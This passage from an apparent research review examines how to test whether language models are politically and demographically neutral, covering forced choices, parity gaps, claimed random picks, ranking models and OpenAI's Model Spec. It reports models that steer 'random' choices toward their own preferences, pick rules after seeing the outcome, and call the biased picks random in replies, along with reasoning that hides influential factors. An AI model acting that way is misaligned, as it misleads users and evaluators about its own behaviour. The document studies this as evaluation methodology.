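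If the GPT models had refused under a rule about which topics to avoid, reasoning before answering should have made little difference. They may instead have tended to refuse quickly, or applied a rule less reliably after discussing the issue at length. Reflection can also change who the model thinks the question is about. Llama 3.3 70B first answered that it was extremely concerned about AI systems using "your personal data". After reflecting, it answered that it was not at all concerned, because an AI has no personal data. An evaluator who saw only the two answer letters would record a complete reversal of opinion.

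Kour and colleagues also asked models directly which side of each debate they aligned with. These direct answers were nearer the middle than the models' answers to specific questions, especially when the choice was between progressive and conservative positions. The models may have withheld a view when asked directly, but a slant in the specific questions, which Llama 3.3 70B drafted, would produce the same gap.

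Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, varied the model's role. Five models answered questions on which people disagree, with "debatable" or a similar reply available. The same models then judged short texts arguing for each side, either by comparing the two or by scoring each out of ten, and finally judged three-round debates. A tie counted as neutral. These are the neutral shares for 100 controversial questions from ProCon:

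| Model | Answering | Comparing two texts | Scoring each text | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 18% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0.3% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0.3% | 26% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 30% | 38% |

How often a model answers neutrally depends partly on whether it is offered a neutral option. When GPT-4o answered freely, without that option, 78% of its answers to these questions were neutral. On another set of questions, where sources on the web conflict, 31% of its answers were neutral without the option and 85% with it.

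Radharapu and colleagues suggest that training may have produced only a facade of neutrality. The fall in ties is weak evidence for that, because the judges were told to assess qualities such as accuracy and depth. A judge with no view on a policy can still rate one essay as better argued. A judge that always picks the first essay would also record no ties, without favouring either side.

They also found that the share of ties hardly changed when different models debated, and took this as a sign that judges keep their original stance. But two sets of debates can have the same share of ties and opposite winners. To find a lean, an evaluator would need to count how often the same side wins when the essays swap places and when the writers change.

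Ties can also occur because the answers give the model nothing to judge. When GPT-4o scored a bare "yes" and a bare "no" on the ProCon questions, ties rose from 23% to 95%, because it gave almost every answer one point out of ten.

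## Forced choices and claims to choose at random

A model can look neutral when it considers options one at a time but favour one when it has to compare two. *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, by Federico Marcuzzi and three co-authors, measures this difference with questions about gender, race and religion. Few of the questions are political, but they pose the same difficulty as political ones, because most contain nothing that would justify favouring either side.

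### One patient at a time, then two

In one question, a patient with kidney disease has a well-matched donor. In the isolated format, the model answers yes or no to whether "the male" should get priority for the transplant, and answers the same question about "the female" in a separate prompt. In the comparative format, the model has to choose between them. The researchers gave both formats to ten open models, told them to reason step by step, and collected 25 answers to each prompt.

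They summarised the answers as a parity gap. For each question, P₊ is the share of the model's preference that goes to one group, and P₋ is the share that goes to the other. With n questions, the gap is

PG = (1/n) Σ (P₊ − P₋).

It is +1 or −1 when the model always favours the same group, and 0 when its preferences balance out.

In the comparative format, P₊ is the fraction of answers that choose that group, averaged over the two orders of the options. Suppose a model picks the woman in 20 of 25 answers when she comes first and in 15 of 25 when she comes second. Her fractions are 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7. The other option's average is 0.3, so the gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A model that always picks the first option gets fractions of 1 and 0 for each group, which average 0.5, so its gap is zero.

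When a model answers about each patient in isolation, it can say yes to both, so P₊ is the yes rate for one patient divided by the sum of the two yes rates. If the model never says yes to either, both shares count as 0.5.

The transplant question comes from the DiscrimEvalGen benchmark. All ten models had isolated gender gaps below 0.05 on this benchmark. Llama 3.1 70B's isolated gap was less than 0.01, but its gap in direct comparisons was 0.77, meaning it picked the woman about 89% of the time. Five other models also favoured women, with comparative gaps between 0.16 and 0.50. The remaining four had comparative gaps of about 0.10 or below.

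These results don't conflict. Someone who would happily accept either tea or coffee may still prefer tea, and only a choice between the two would show it. So an isolated gap near zero could reflect either indifference or a slight lean. A large comparative gap, like any lopsided set of forced answers, can exaggerate a slight lean.

The exaggeration is easiest to see when the comparison asks for a guess. One benchmark shows the model an abusive message and asks whether a man or a woman is more likely to have written it. A model that estimated that men write 60% of such messages would be right most often by answering "man" every time, which would produce the largest possible gap. Nine of the ten models had gaps above 0.8 on this benchmark.

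Marcuzzi and colleagues also tested questions whose text settles the answer. In one question from the BBQ benchmark, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary. Comparative gaps on such questions ranged from 0.06 to 0.34. When the text added facts that identified the right person, such as that the man was taking the notes, no gap exceeded 0.05 in either format, and the difference between formats mostly vanished. The models' leanings therefore affected answers mainly when the text left the question open, much as the format did in Huang's data.

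The gaps also shrank when models had to answer at once instead of reasoning first. Llama 3.1 70B's gap on DiscrimEvalGen fell from 0.77 to 0.24. The researchers conclude that reasoning amplifies bias, and in the three models they checked, it made the gaps more consistent across 54 versions of the prompt. But models may pick by position more often when they answer at once, which would also shrink the gap. Separate results for each order of the options would show how much of the change comes from position.

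### What the option to decline changes

The researchers then added a third option, "Prefer not to answer", which always came last. These are averages for the ten models on the gender questions, ignoring the direction of each gap:

| Comparison | Declined | Gap when forced | Gap with the option to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentence is odder (StereoSet) | 6% | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Which sentence is odder (RedditBias) | 20% | 0.72 | 0.76 |
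| Who wrote an abusive message | 29% | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Who should get a benefit (DiscrimEvalGen) | 87% | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Who had a given role (BBQ) | 95% | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the option to decline makes little difference and that declining hides a lean. The first three rows fit the first conclusion, since models mostly kept choosing and their gaps barely moved. On BBQ, however, the gap shrank for nine of the ten models. On DiscrimEvalGen, it fell by at least 0.05 for four models, rose by at least that much for two, and changed little for the rest.

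The smaller gaps on BBQ are not good evidence that the lean went away, because of how the researchers scored abstentions. They left neutral answers out of the fractions, but if all 25 answers to a prompt were neutral, they gave each group 0.5. This treats a question the model never answered as if it had chosen each group equally often. A model that always declines 90 out of 100 questions and always picks the woman on the other ten would have a gap of only 0.1, although every choice it made favoured the woman.

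DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B shows how much this can matter. It declined 99.5% of the time on BBQ, so it gave an average of one definite answer for every eight sets of 25. At least seven sets in eight therefore contained no definite answer and counted as balanced, which limited the gap to about 0.125. The gap was 0.08, roughly two-thirds of that maximum, so when the model did take a side, it must have favoured the same group most of the time, and more heavily than its forced gap of 0.24 suggests.

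But these few answers may not be typical. If a model declines when it has little preference and chooses when it has a strong one, as the neutral answers in *Mind the Gap* suggest, its definite answers will be lopsided even if most of its abstentions hide no preference. An evaluator should report how many definite answers there were as well as how they split, and calculate the uncertainty by question, because 20 answers to one question are not 20 independent pieces of evidence.

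Declining was also the right response to these BBQ questions, since nobody could tell from the text who the secretary was. The high rate may therefore reflect a sensible rule, although the researchers acknowledge that models could have seen BBQ in training. But the rate was a poor guide to bias, because on BBQ and DiscrimEvalGen the models' ranking by how often they declined was almost unrelated to their ranking by parity gap.

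### Answers that models called random

Models that had no way to decline sometimes wrote that they would choose at random. To test this, Marcuzzi and colleagues swapped the order of the options and counted how often the model chose the same person or sentence as before. A model that always preferred the same person or sentence would do so 100% of the time, a model that always chose the same position would do so 0% of the time, and a model that chose at random with equal odds would do so 50% of the time on average.

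However, 50% doesn't prove that the choices were random. If a model has a fixed target on half the questions and a fixed position on the other half, it also scores 50% without ever choosing at random. More generally, let t be the share of questions with a fixed target and f the share with a fixed position, with fair coin flips on the rest. The rate of choosing the same target is then

A = 1/2 + (t − f)/2.

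The swap test measures only the difference between t and f. A rate of 76% means that fixed targets outnumber fixed positions by 52 percentage points, but it doesn't show how many of the other choices were random.

Of the 50 such rates, one for each of ten models on each of five benchmarks, 45 were above 55% and the other five were below 45%. This is strong evidence against fair coin flips, but it doesn't show that the choices were deterministic. A model that gives one target an 86% chance in both orders will also choose the same target about 76% of the time. The 25 answers to each prompt could show whether the choices were deterministic, because a deterministic choice would produce 25 identical answers.

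A model can also have a high rate without favouring one group overall. On DiscrimEvalGen, Qwen3.6-35B chose the same person 79% of the time in its supposedly random answers, yet its overall parity gap was only 0.03. It probably favoured the man in some scenarios and the woman in others.

Position effects may also partly explain why larger models tended to have larger parity gaps. In the swap test on DiscrimEvalGen, Llama 3.1 8B chose the same person 43% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 90% of the time. The smaller model's choices therefore depended more on position, which pulls the parity gap towards zero.

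The researchers identified claims of randomness with a loose keyword search, which included "random" and "coin flip" but also "ambiguous", "not sure", "equally" and "either". A model that wrote "the text is ambiguous, but secretaries are usually women" would count as claiming randomness, even though it gave a reason for its choice.

They therefore ran a cleaner test, telling the models to answer randomly. R1-Distill-Llama-70B hardly changed, with its gap on DiscrimEvalGen going from 0.50 to 0.52. But the gap for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.65 to 0.03 on StereoSet and from 0.85 to 0.15 on the abusive messages. Two recent Qwen models had gaps within 0.12 of zero on every benchmark except the abusive messages. The instruction removed most of the lean in gpt-oss-120b and the two Qwen models, though picking answers by their position would also have produced a small gap.

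### Picking a weekend activity at random

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested whether a model's random choices follow its stated preferences. They listed 100 things a group of friends could do on a weekend in Los Angeles, such as going on a hike, a hunting trip or to a political rally. Each model rated, from 0 to 100, how much it liked each activity. In separate conversations, it then saw 10,000 random pairs and had to pick one activity from each completely at random.

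If the picks were random, how often a model chose an activity should have been unrelated to its rating. In one version of the test, the model had no tools. In the others, it could use a clock that gave the time to a millionth of a second or a function that flipped a fair coin. These are the correlations between ratings and picks at high reasoning settings:

| Model | No tool | Clock | Coin flip |
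|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

With the coin, none of the correlations was clearly different from zero. A clock should have worked just as well if the model fixed a rule in advance, such as "an even last digit means option 1". GPT-5.5 checked the clock every time but often chose its rule after seeing the time. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same when choosing between climbing Mount Baldy, which it had rated 73, and bottle service at a nightclub, which it had rated 20.5. In one conversation, its rule was that an even number meant option 1, which selected the hike. In another, that rule would have selected the nightclub, so the model used a different rule that selected the hike.

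A coin leaves less room for this because people conventionally assign heads to the first option. An evaluator can prevent it entirely by having the model state its rule in one message and showing it the time only in the next.

A correlation shows how closely the picks follow the ratings, but not how many picks were biased. To estimate that, Betley and colleagues used the share of pairs in which the model picked the activity it had rated higher, p. Suppose that a share b of answers always go to the favourite and the rest are fair coin flips. The coin flips also land on the favourite half the time, so

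p = b + (1 − b)/2, which gives b = 2(p − 0.5).

If the model picks its favourite 70% of the time, the estimate is that 40% of its answers were biased. The parity gap for a forced choice, p − (1 − p), also equals 2(p − 0.5). But as with Converse's coin-flippers, a model that gives its favourite a 70% chance in every pair would produce the same figure, so the estimate can't show which answers were biased.

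At the maximum reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias even without tools. Betley and colleagues suggest that models may intend to choose fairly but need a lot of reasoning to correct for their preferences. This result doesn't show that the picks were random, because a model that always chose option 1 from randomly drawn pairs would also show no correlation. Opus 4.8 had a correlation of 0.46 one setting lower, so an evaluator should test a model at the setting its users will have.

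The models might also have been choosing what was best for the friends. A low rating for hunting or nightclubs could reflect concern about injury or expense. To test this, the researchers had the models rate how good each activity would be for the user's welfare and reputation. Without tools, GPT-5.5's picks correlated with these ratings at 0.80, almost as strongly as with its preferences. The researchers then calculated partial correlations, which measure how well one rating predicts the picks after removing what the other rating explains.

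| Model and setting | Preference | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no tool | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.5, clock | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no tool | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tool | 0.14 | 0.35 |

Preferences explain Gemini's picks better than the user's welfare does, and the same is true of GPT-5.5's picks when it had the clock. Without the clock, both ratings helped predict GPT-5.5's picks, while the user's welfare better explained Opus 4.8's. The two ratings were so similar that small differences in how precisely each was measured could affect these results. Betley and colleagues don't rule out the welfare explanation, but the picks weren't random under either one.

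The models seldom disclosed this bias in their reasoning, and did so even less often in their replies to the user. Their reasoning usually described the choice as random, or as the best they could do without true randomness. In some cases, a model settled on its preferred activity in its reasoning and then described the choice as random in its reply.

### Whether to believe a report of no preference

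In the leisure experiment, GPT-5.5's ratings of individual activities predicted its picks well, but its statements that those picks were random were often misleading. An evaluator may therefore learn more by asking a model to rate the specific options than by asking whether it has a preference.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because the reasoning can omit a factor that influenced the choice. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) changed single details in job, loan and university applications, then checked whether the decision changed and whether the reasoning cited the detail. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. The effects were small, and detecting this one took 2,500 applications,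 so a test with 100 answers could easily miss a lean of this size.

A false report of neutrality need not be deliberate, because a model may be unable to describe its own tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well models predict their own behaviour, using nine evaluations of behaviour such as demographic bias and giving in to pushback. Models predicted how often they would behave in a given way under different conditions, and the researchers compared the predictions with measured rates.

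| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its prediction about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |

The models' answers about themselves were no more informative than their answers about AI in general. They were also more flattering. When models predicted rates of harmful behaviour from a description, their predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general. On demographic bias, where models differed a lot and self-knowledge would have been especially useful, the correlation for predictions from a description was −0.11.

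If most models say the same thing about themselves, the statement carries little information about any one of them. Suppose that 98% of models without a political lean say they have none, and 95% of models with a lean say the same. An evaluator who starts with even odds that a model has no lean should raise that probability only to about 51% after the model says it has none.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem within individual models. How strongly a model agreed with a statement did not consistently correspond to how it behaved in matching scenarios, and for several traits the relationship was negative.

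A model can even have a consistent preference that it reports badly. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cared about a washing machine's noise and price. The training included the choices but never the preferences. Partway through, the preferences shown in the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but only 0.25 with the preferences it reported. By a later stage, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. An evaluator who relied on the model's reports at the earlier stage would have badly misjudged its preferences.

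Atkinson and his co-authors also looked inside the models for a sign of when such reports are accurate. They compared the trained components that mattered for making a choice with those that mattered for describing it. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, the similarity averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't. This comparison could eventually help an evaluator check a report of neutrality without relying on its wording. But the result so far comes from one narrow task with artificial preferences, and the method requires access to the model's weights.

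Some earlier experiments seemed to show that models can observe their own internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two kinds. In the first, models had learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity, but simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well or better. In the second, Anthropic's Claude models could sometimes detect that researchers had altered their internal activity. Singh and his co-authors couldn't test those models, but they found that four open models often reported tampering when the prompt was unusual and nothing had been altered. There is better evidence that models have a narrower ability to predict their own behaviour. In a 2024 study by Felix Binder and others, which the paper cites, models trained for this task predicted their own behaviour better than other models with the same information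 could.

An evaluator can check a model's report of neutrality by asking both that model and a second one to predict the first model's choices. For a petrol tax, the evaluator would ask each how many times out of 100 the first model would support the tax if forced to choose, then run the 100 choices, half with each option first. If the first model predicts 50 and supports the tax 90 times, its report was wrong. If it repeatedly predicts its own choices better than the second model does, across many issues, its reports deserve some weight.

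## One noisy ranking or several consistent ones

Suppose a model supports a petrol tax in 50 of 100 forced choices, with order and wording balanced. It may be answering at random, or it may take a firm left-wing line in half of its conversations and a firm right-wing line in the other half. The average is the same either way, but each user sees only one conversation, and in the second case it is one-sided.

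Most methods for measuring a model's preferences assume that the model has a single ranking of the options and treat every inconsistency as noise, so they can't detect when a model has several consistent rankings.

### One score per option

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a strength, s. The probability that a respondent picks A over B is

P(A over B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

If A, B and C have strengths of 9, 3 and 1, the respondent picks A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% of the time and A over C 90% of the time. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to 20,000 choices that each of eight models made between films. GPT-5.4 picked critics' favourites over box-office hits 87.8% of the time. But the models ranked films differently when asked which they would recommend to a general audience than when asked which they preferred,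 so even a well-fitting ranking may hold for only one kind of question.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a related method, the Thurstone model. It treats each option's value as a random draw from a bell curve with mean m and variance v, and the respondent picks whichever option has the higher draw:

P(A over B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(v_A + v_B)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They had 23 models choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. In the largest models the rate was below 1%, so those models were clearly not answering at random.

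A low rate of cycles is weaker evidence that a model has only one ranking. Suppose a model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 60% of the time. Its majority choices contain no cycle, but no set of Bradley–Terry strengths could produce those rates, because they violate strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates.

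### Testing for a single ranking

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used this condition to test seven open-weight models. Each model compared every pair of items within each of four 50-item lists. Two tasks had right answers, asking which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two asked which joke is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment. The researchers repeated each comparison in four versions of the prompt, with the items in both orders and labelled with random letters. The models had no neutral option.

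For every set of three items, the researchers measured how far the model fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They then estimated how large the shortfall would be if the answers came from a single ranking. To do this, they ordered the items by average win rate, fitted a curve in which a bigger gap between two items never made the higher one less likely to win, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it. The real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

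The result also held within each combination of prompt and order, so pooling different prompts did not create the inconsistency. But with this much data, even a tiny departure is statistically significant. The typical excess over the simulations was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the answers. But a single ranking can fail the test if some options are noisier than others. Suppose that in the Thurstone model A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 9, 0.25 and 0.25. A then beats B 63% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat C at least 92% of the time, but it does so only 74% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues let each option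 have its own variance, so the test doesn't rule out their version of a single ranking. The test also uses average win rates in place of the underlying scores, an approximation that works best when the scores are close together.

### Several rankings that average out

A model could also produce such inconsistencies by switching between rankings that are each consistent. Suppose a model has to choose how to spend petrol tax revenue, and each answer is based on one of three priorities, picked at random.

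| Priority | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Buses | Hospitals | Roads |
| Health | Hospitals | Roads | Buses |
| Drivers | Roads | Buses | Hospitals |

Buses beat hospitals under two of the three priorities, hospitals beat roads under two, and roads beat buses under two. The model therefore makes each of these choices two-thirds of the time, and the choices form a cycle. Each option wins half of its comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit would give all three the same strength. The evaluator would then report that the model was indifferent, although it favours one option in every pair by two to one.

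This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with priorities in place of voters. It also resembles Zaller and Feldman's account, in which people answer from whichever consideration comes to mind, except that here each priority gives a complete ranking.

Chawla and colleagues built a statistical model of this process. For each comparison, the respondent uses ranking k with probability π_k. Under that ranking, the probability of picking item i over item j is

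α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_ik − θ_jk).

Here σ is the logistic function, and θ_ik is the score of item i in ranking k (the logarithm of its Bradley–Terry strength). With probability α_k, the respondent ignores the scores and flips a fair coin. The researchers added this term because models sometimes write that they are picking at random. When α_k = 1, every answer is random, as with Converse's coin-flippers.

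The researchers summarise the result as an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k), where π_k is the share of the time ranking k is used. Two rankings used equally often count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as 1.38. The fit allowed at most five rankings, and asterisks mark fits that failed the researchers' convergence checks.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
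|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

The values near five are doubtful as counts of rankings because they are close to the maximum, and because in simulations the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. The method also found a single ranking for Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine dilemmas, where the earlier test had rejected one, so failing that test doesn't mean that a model has several rankings.

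The better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers fitted the model to four-fifths of the pairs and predicted the answers to the rest. In most cases, several rankings predicted the held-out answers at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine dilemmas and half-lives.

### Whether the rankings are points of view

The rankings on the Moral Machine dilemmas might be read as moral outlooks. In the human data, the largest component, with 59% of the weight, favored protecting vulnerable people such as children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored protecting doctors, executives and other high-status people who were obeying the law. Gemma 4 31B's only ranking resembled the largest human component, with a correlation of 0.68.

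However, four of the seven models also needed two or more rankings for city populations, which involve no values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call these persistent errors about particular items structured confusion. With policies, too, a model that is unsure what a carbon border tax does might rank it high in some answers and low in others without switching between political outlooks.

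A single ranking does not guarantee a considered view either. OLMo 3 7B needed only one ranking for half-lives, and the researchers suggest that models that know little about the subject may settle on one uninformative ranking.

The inconsistencies could also come from one fixed rule that compares different features in different pairs, such as age when the ages differ and occupation when they don't. One check is to add up how often the model makes each of the three choices in a cycle. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of them, so if the model draws from the same mix of rankings every time, the total can't exceed 200%. The bus, hospital and road example reaches exactly 200%. If each rate were 90%, the total would be 270%, which no such mix could explain.

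Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons. They also describe the rankings as a summary of behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism behind it.

### Opposed rankings that look like coin flips

The case that matters most for neutrality is the one that pairwise choices can't reveal. Suppose that a model uses one ranking half the time and its exact reverse the other half. If the first makes it pick A over B with probability p, the second does so with probability 1 − p, and the average is

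p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2.

This is true of every pair, however strong the two rankings are. A model that always gives left-wing answers in half its conversations and right-wing answers in the rest will therefore produce the same pairwise results as one that flips coins. Asking about each pair more times in separate conversations would not distinguish the two models.

*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of this kind, in which different pairs of opposed rankings all lead to 50% on every comparison. It also proves that, with two Bradley–Terry rankings and at least five items, the choice probabilities determine both rankings for all but a mathematically negligible set of scores and weights. This is more reassuring for someone studying film tastes than for an auditor, who needs to rule out a balanced pair of opposites.

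A model that follows one ranking but flips a coin with probability α has the same choice probabilities as a model that uses that ranking with weight 1 − α/2 and its reverse with weight α/2. For example, flipping a coin 20% of the time is indistinguishable from reversing the whole ranking 10% of the time. The effective number of rankings is 1 under the first description and 1.38 under the second. So the coin-flip term in the mixture model can account for choices that come from a genuine opposing view, even when the two views have unequal weights.

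### Asking related questions in one conversation

An evaluator can distinguish one noisy ranking from several consistent ones by collecting several answers that come from the same ranking. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier methods relied on knowing that a group of comparisons came from the same ranking, which is much more informative than the same comparisons taken separately. An evaluator can get such a group from a language model by asking it related questions in one conversation.

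Suppose an evaluator asks five questions about taxes and spending, each with a left-wing and a right-wing answer, and two models both split evenly on every question across many conversations. The first model flips a coin for each answer, so all five answers fall on the same side in 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, of conversations. The second picks a side at random at the start of each conversation and follows it 90% of the time, so all five answers fall on the same side in 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 59%, of conversations.

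Survey researchers measure this kind of coherence with Cronbach's alpha, which, as *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) points out, depends on linked answers from the same respondent. For r questions it is

r/(r − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score).

If left and right count as −1 and +1, it is 0 for the coin-flipper and 0.90 for the model that takes sides.

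*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment so far. Six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, answered a questionnaire of 57 items about 19 values. They completed the whole questionnaire in one session, 300 times for each type of prompt. If they had adopted temporary points of view, their answers should have varied between sessions but been consistent within each one. With a plain prompt, the models tended either to give nearly the same answers every time or to contradict themselves about the same value. Different and coherent profiles appeared only when the prompt assigned a personality, and naming a value to emphasise was the most effective way to do this. At temperature 0.7, naming a value reduced the distance between GPT-4's pattern of answers and the human pattern from 0.88 to 0.22.

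So these models could keep to a point of view but did not seem to adopt one unprompted. They are old, though, and the questionnaire was about personal values, so a current model might behave differently on political questions.

Coherent answers would not prove that the model had a point of view before the first question. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to a player in twenty questions who never picks an object and only makes sure that each answer fits the previous ones. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes the point with a game in which a model is asked to choose a secret number. If the evaluator keeps the temperature at zero until the final question and then raises it, the model may give different numbers in different games. The games are identical up to that question, so the model can't have chosen those different numbers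 beforehand.

Likewise, 100 conversations that start with the same prompt are identical until the model samples its first token. If the model answers in one word, the conversations can begin to differ in outlook only at that word. A chance "yes" on the petrol tax may then make the later answers more left-wing. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models became more confident in an earlier answer when they could see it. If the model reasons first, it may settle on a side during the reasoning, which is where Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for their rankings.

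An evaluator can test how much the reasoning matters by writing the model's first answer for it, without any reasoning, as "yes" in half of the conversations and "no" in the other half. If the later answers follow the planted ones as closely as they follow the model's own, the visible answer is enough to explain the coherence. This control is pointless for a model that answers in one word, because the planted text is the same as what the model would have written. The cause matters less to the user, since a conversation that starts with a random answer and then stays on that side is still one-sided.

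A model that can see its earlier answers can also appear more consistent than it is. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave older models a 120-item personality questionnaire in three option orders. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores matched across all three orders on 12% of items when it answered each item separately, and on 59% when it could see its earlier answers. They attribute the gain to the model using those answers as examples. Evaluators can check for simple copying by mixing the direction of the questions, so that someone who favours a tax has to say "yes" to raising it and "no" to freezing it.

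The opposite can happen too. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models the same question 30 times, either in separate conversations or in a single one. On questions that called for a random choice, the average share of GPT-4o's most common answer fell from 77% in separate conversations to 29% in a single one, because the model evened out its answers. On questions that asked for a preference, it fell only from 89% to 68%. Vo and colleagues treat a preference that persists in a single conversation as genuine, but a model may also read the repetition as a request for a different answer.

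A model that tries to look balanced might do the same with political questions, giving a left-leaning answer to one and a right-leaning answer to the next. It would then produce fewer one-sided conversations than coin flips would. In 100 conversations of five questions each, coin flips should produce about six in which all five answers lean the same way, and the chance of getting none is about 0.2%. If none appear, the model is probably balancing its answers against one another, and its even split on the petrol tax is neither random noise nor two opposed points of view.

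## Developers' rules on withholding opinions and how neutrality is scored

Some developers publish rules about when their models should take no side, and an evaluator can check a model's abstentions against them.

### OpenAI's rule for contested questions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document about how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, the desired behavior depends on the kind of request.

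| Request | What OpenAI wants |
|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | An answer based on the best evidence |
| Should euthanasia be legal? | Laws, norms and differing views, but no stance |
| Should slavery be legal? | A clear statement that slavery is wrong |
| Should tall people be allowed to play sports? | A plain yes |
| Argue for a three-storey limit on city buildings | The argument, as requested |

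Under OpenAI's rule, a model should withhold its opinion on the petrol tax, as it should on euthanasia, but not on slavery. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, and the model gives the arguments on each side without a verdict. If a model gave a both-sides answer on both the petrol tax and slavery, its abstentions would look more like a response style than a principle. Refusing to discuss the petrol tax at all would also break the rule, because OpenAI regards avoiding a controversial topic as a way of pushing an agenda.

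Someone still has to judge which questions have no reasonable opposing answer, and that judgement could be biased. OpenAI also wants models to give each view space in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, so a balanced reply need not give every view equal space.

A model that follows the rule on withholding opinions may still have a lean. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, OpenAI accepts either a statement that it has no opinion or a summary of both sides. The model may simply have learned in training to say that it has no opinion.

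If the user insists on an answer, OpenAI's example of a good reply is to flip an imaginary coin and land on "yes". An evaluator can test whether such flips are random by demanding an answer in many conversations. Half can ask whether to raise the petrol tax and half whether to leave it alone, in case the model has learned to land on "yes" every time. An even split between the two policies is far from certain, because the "random" picks in Betley and colleagues' experiment often matched the models' preferences.

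Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can override the default. For example, they can tell a model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and it should comply. In ChatGPT, however, OpenAI commits not to use its own background instructions to compromise objectivity (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). An evaluator therefore needs to know which instructions a model had before calling its one-sided answer a lean.

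### Asking for help with both sides

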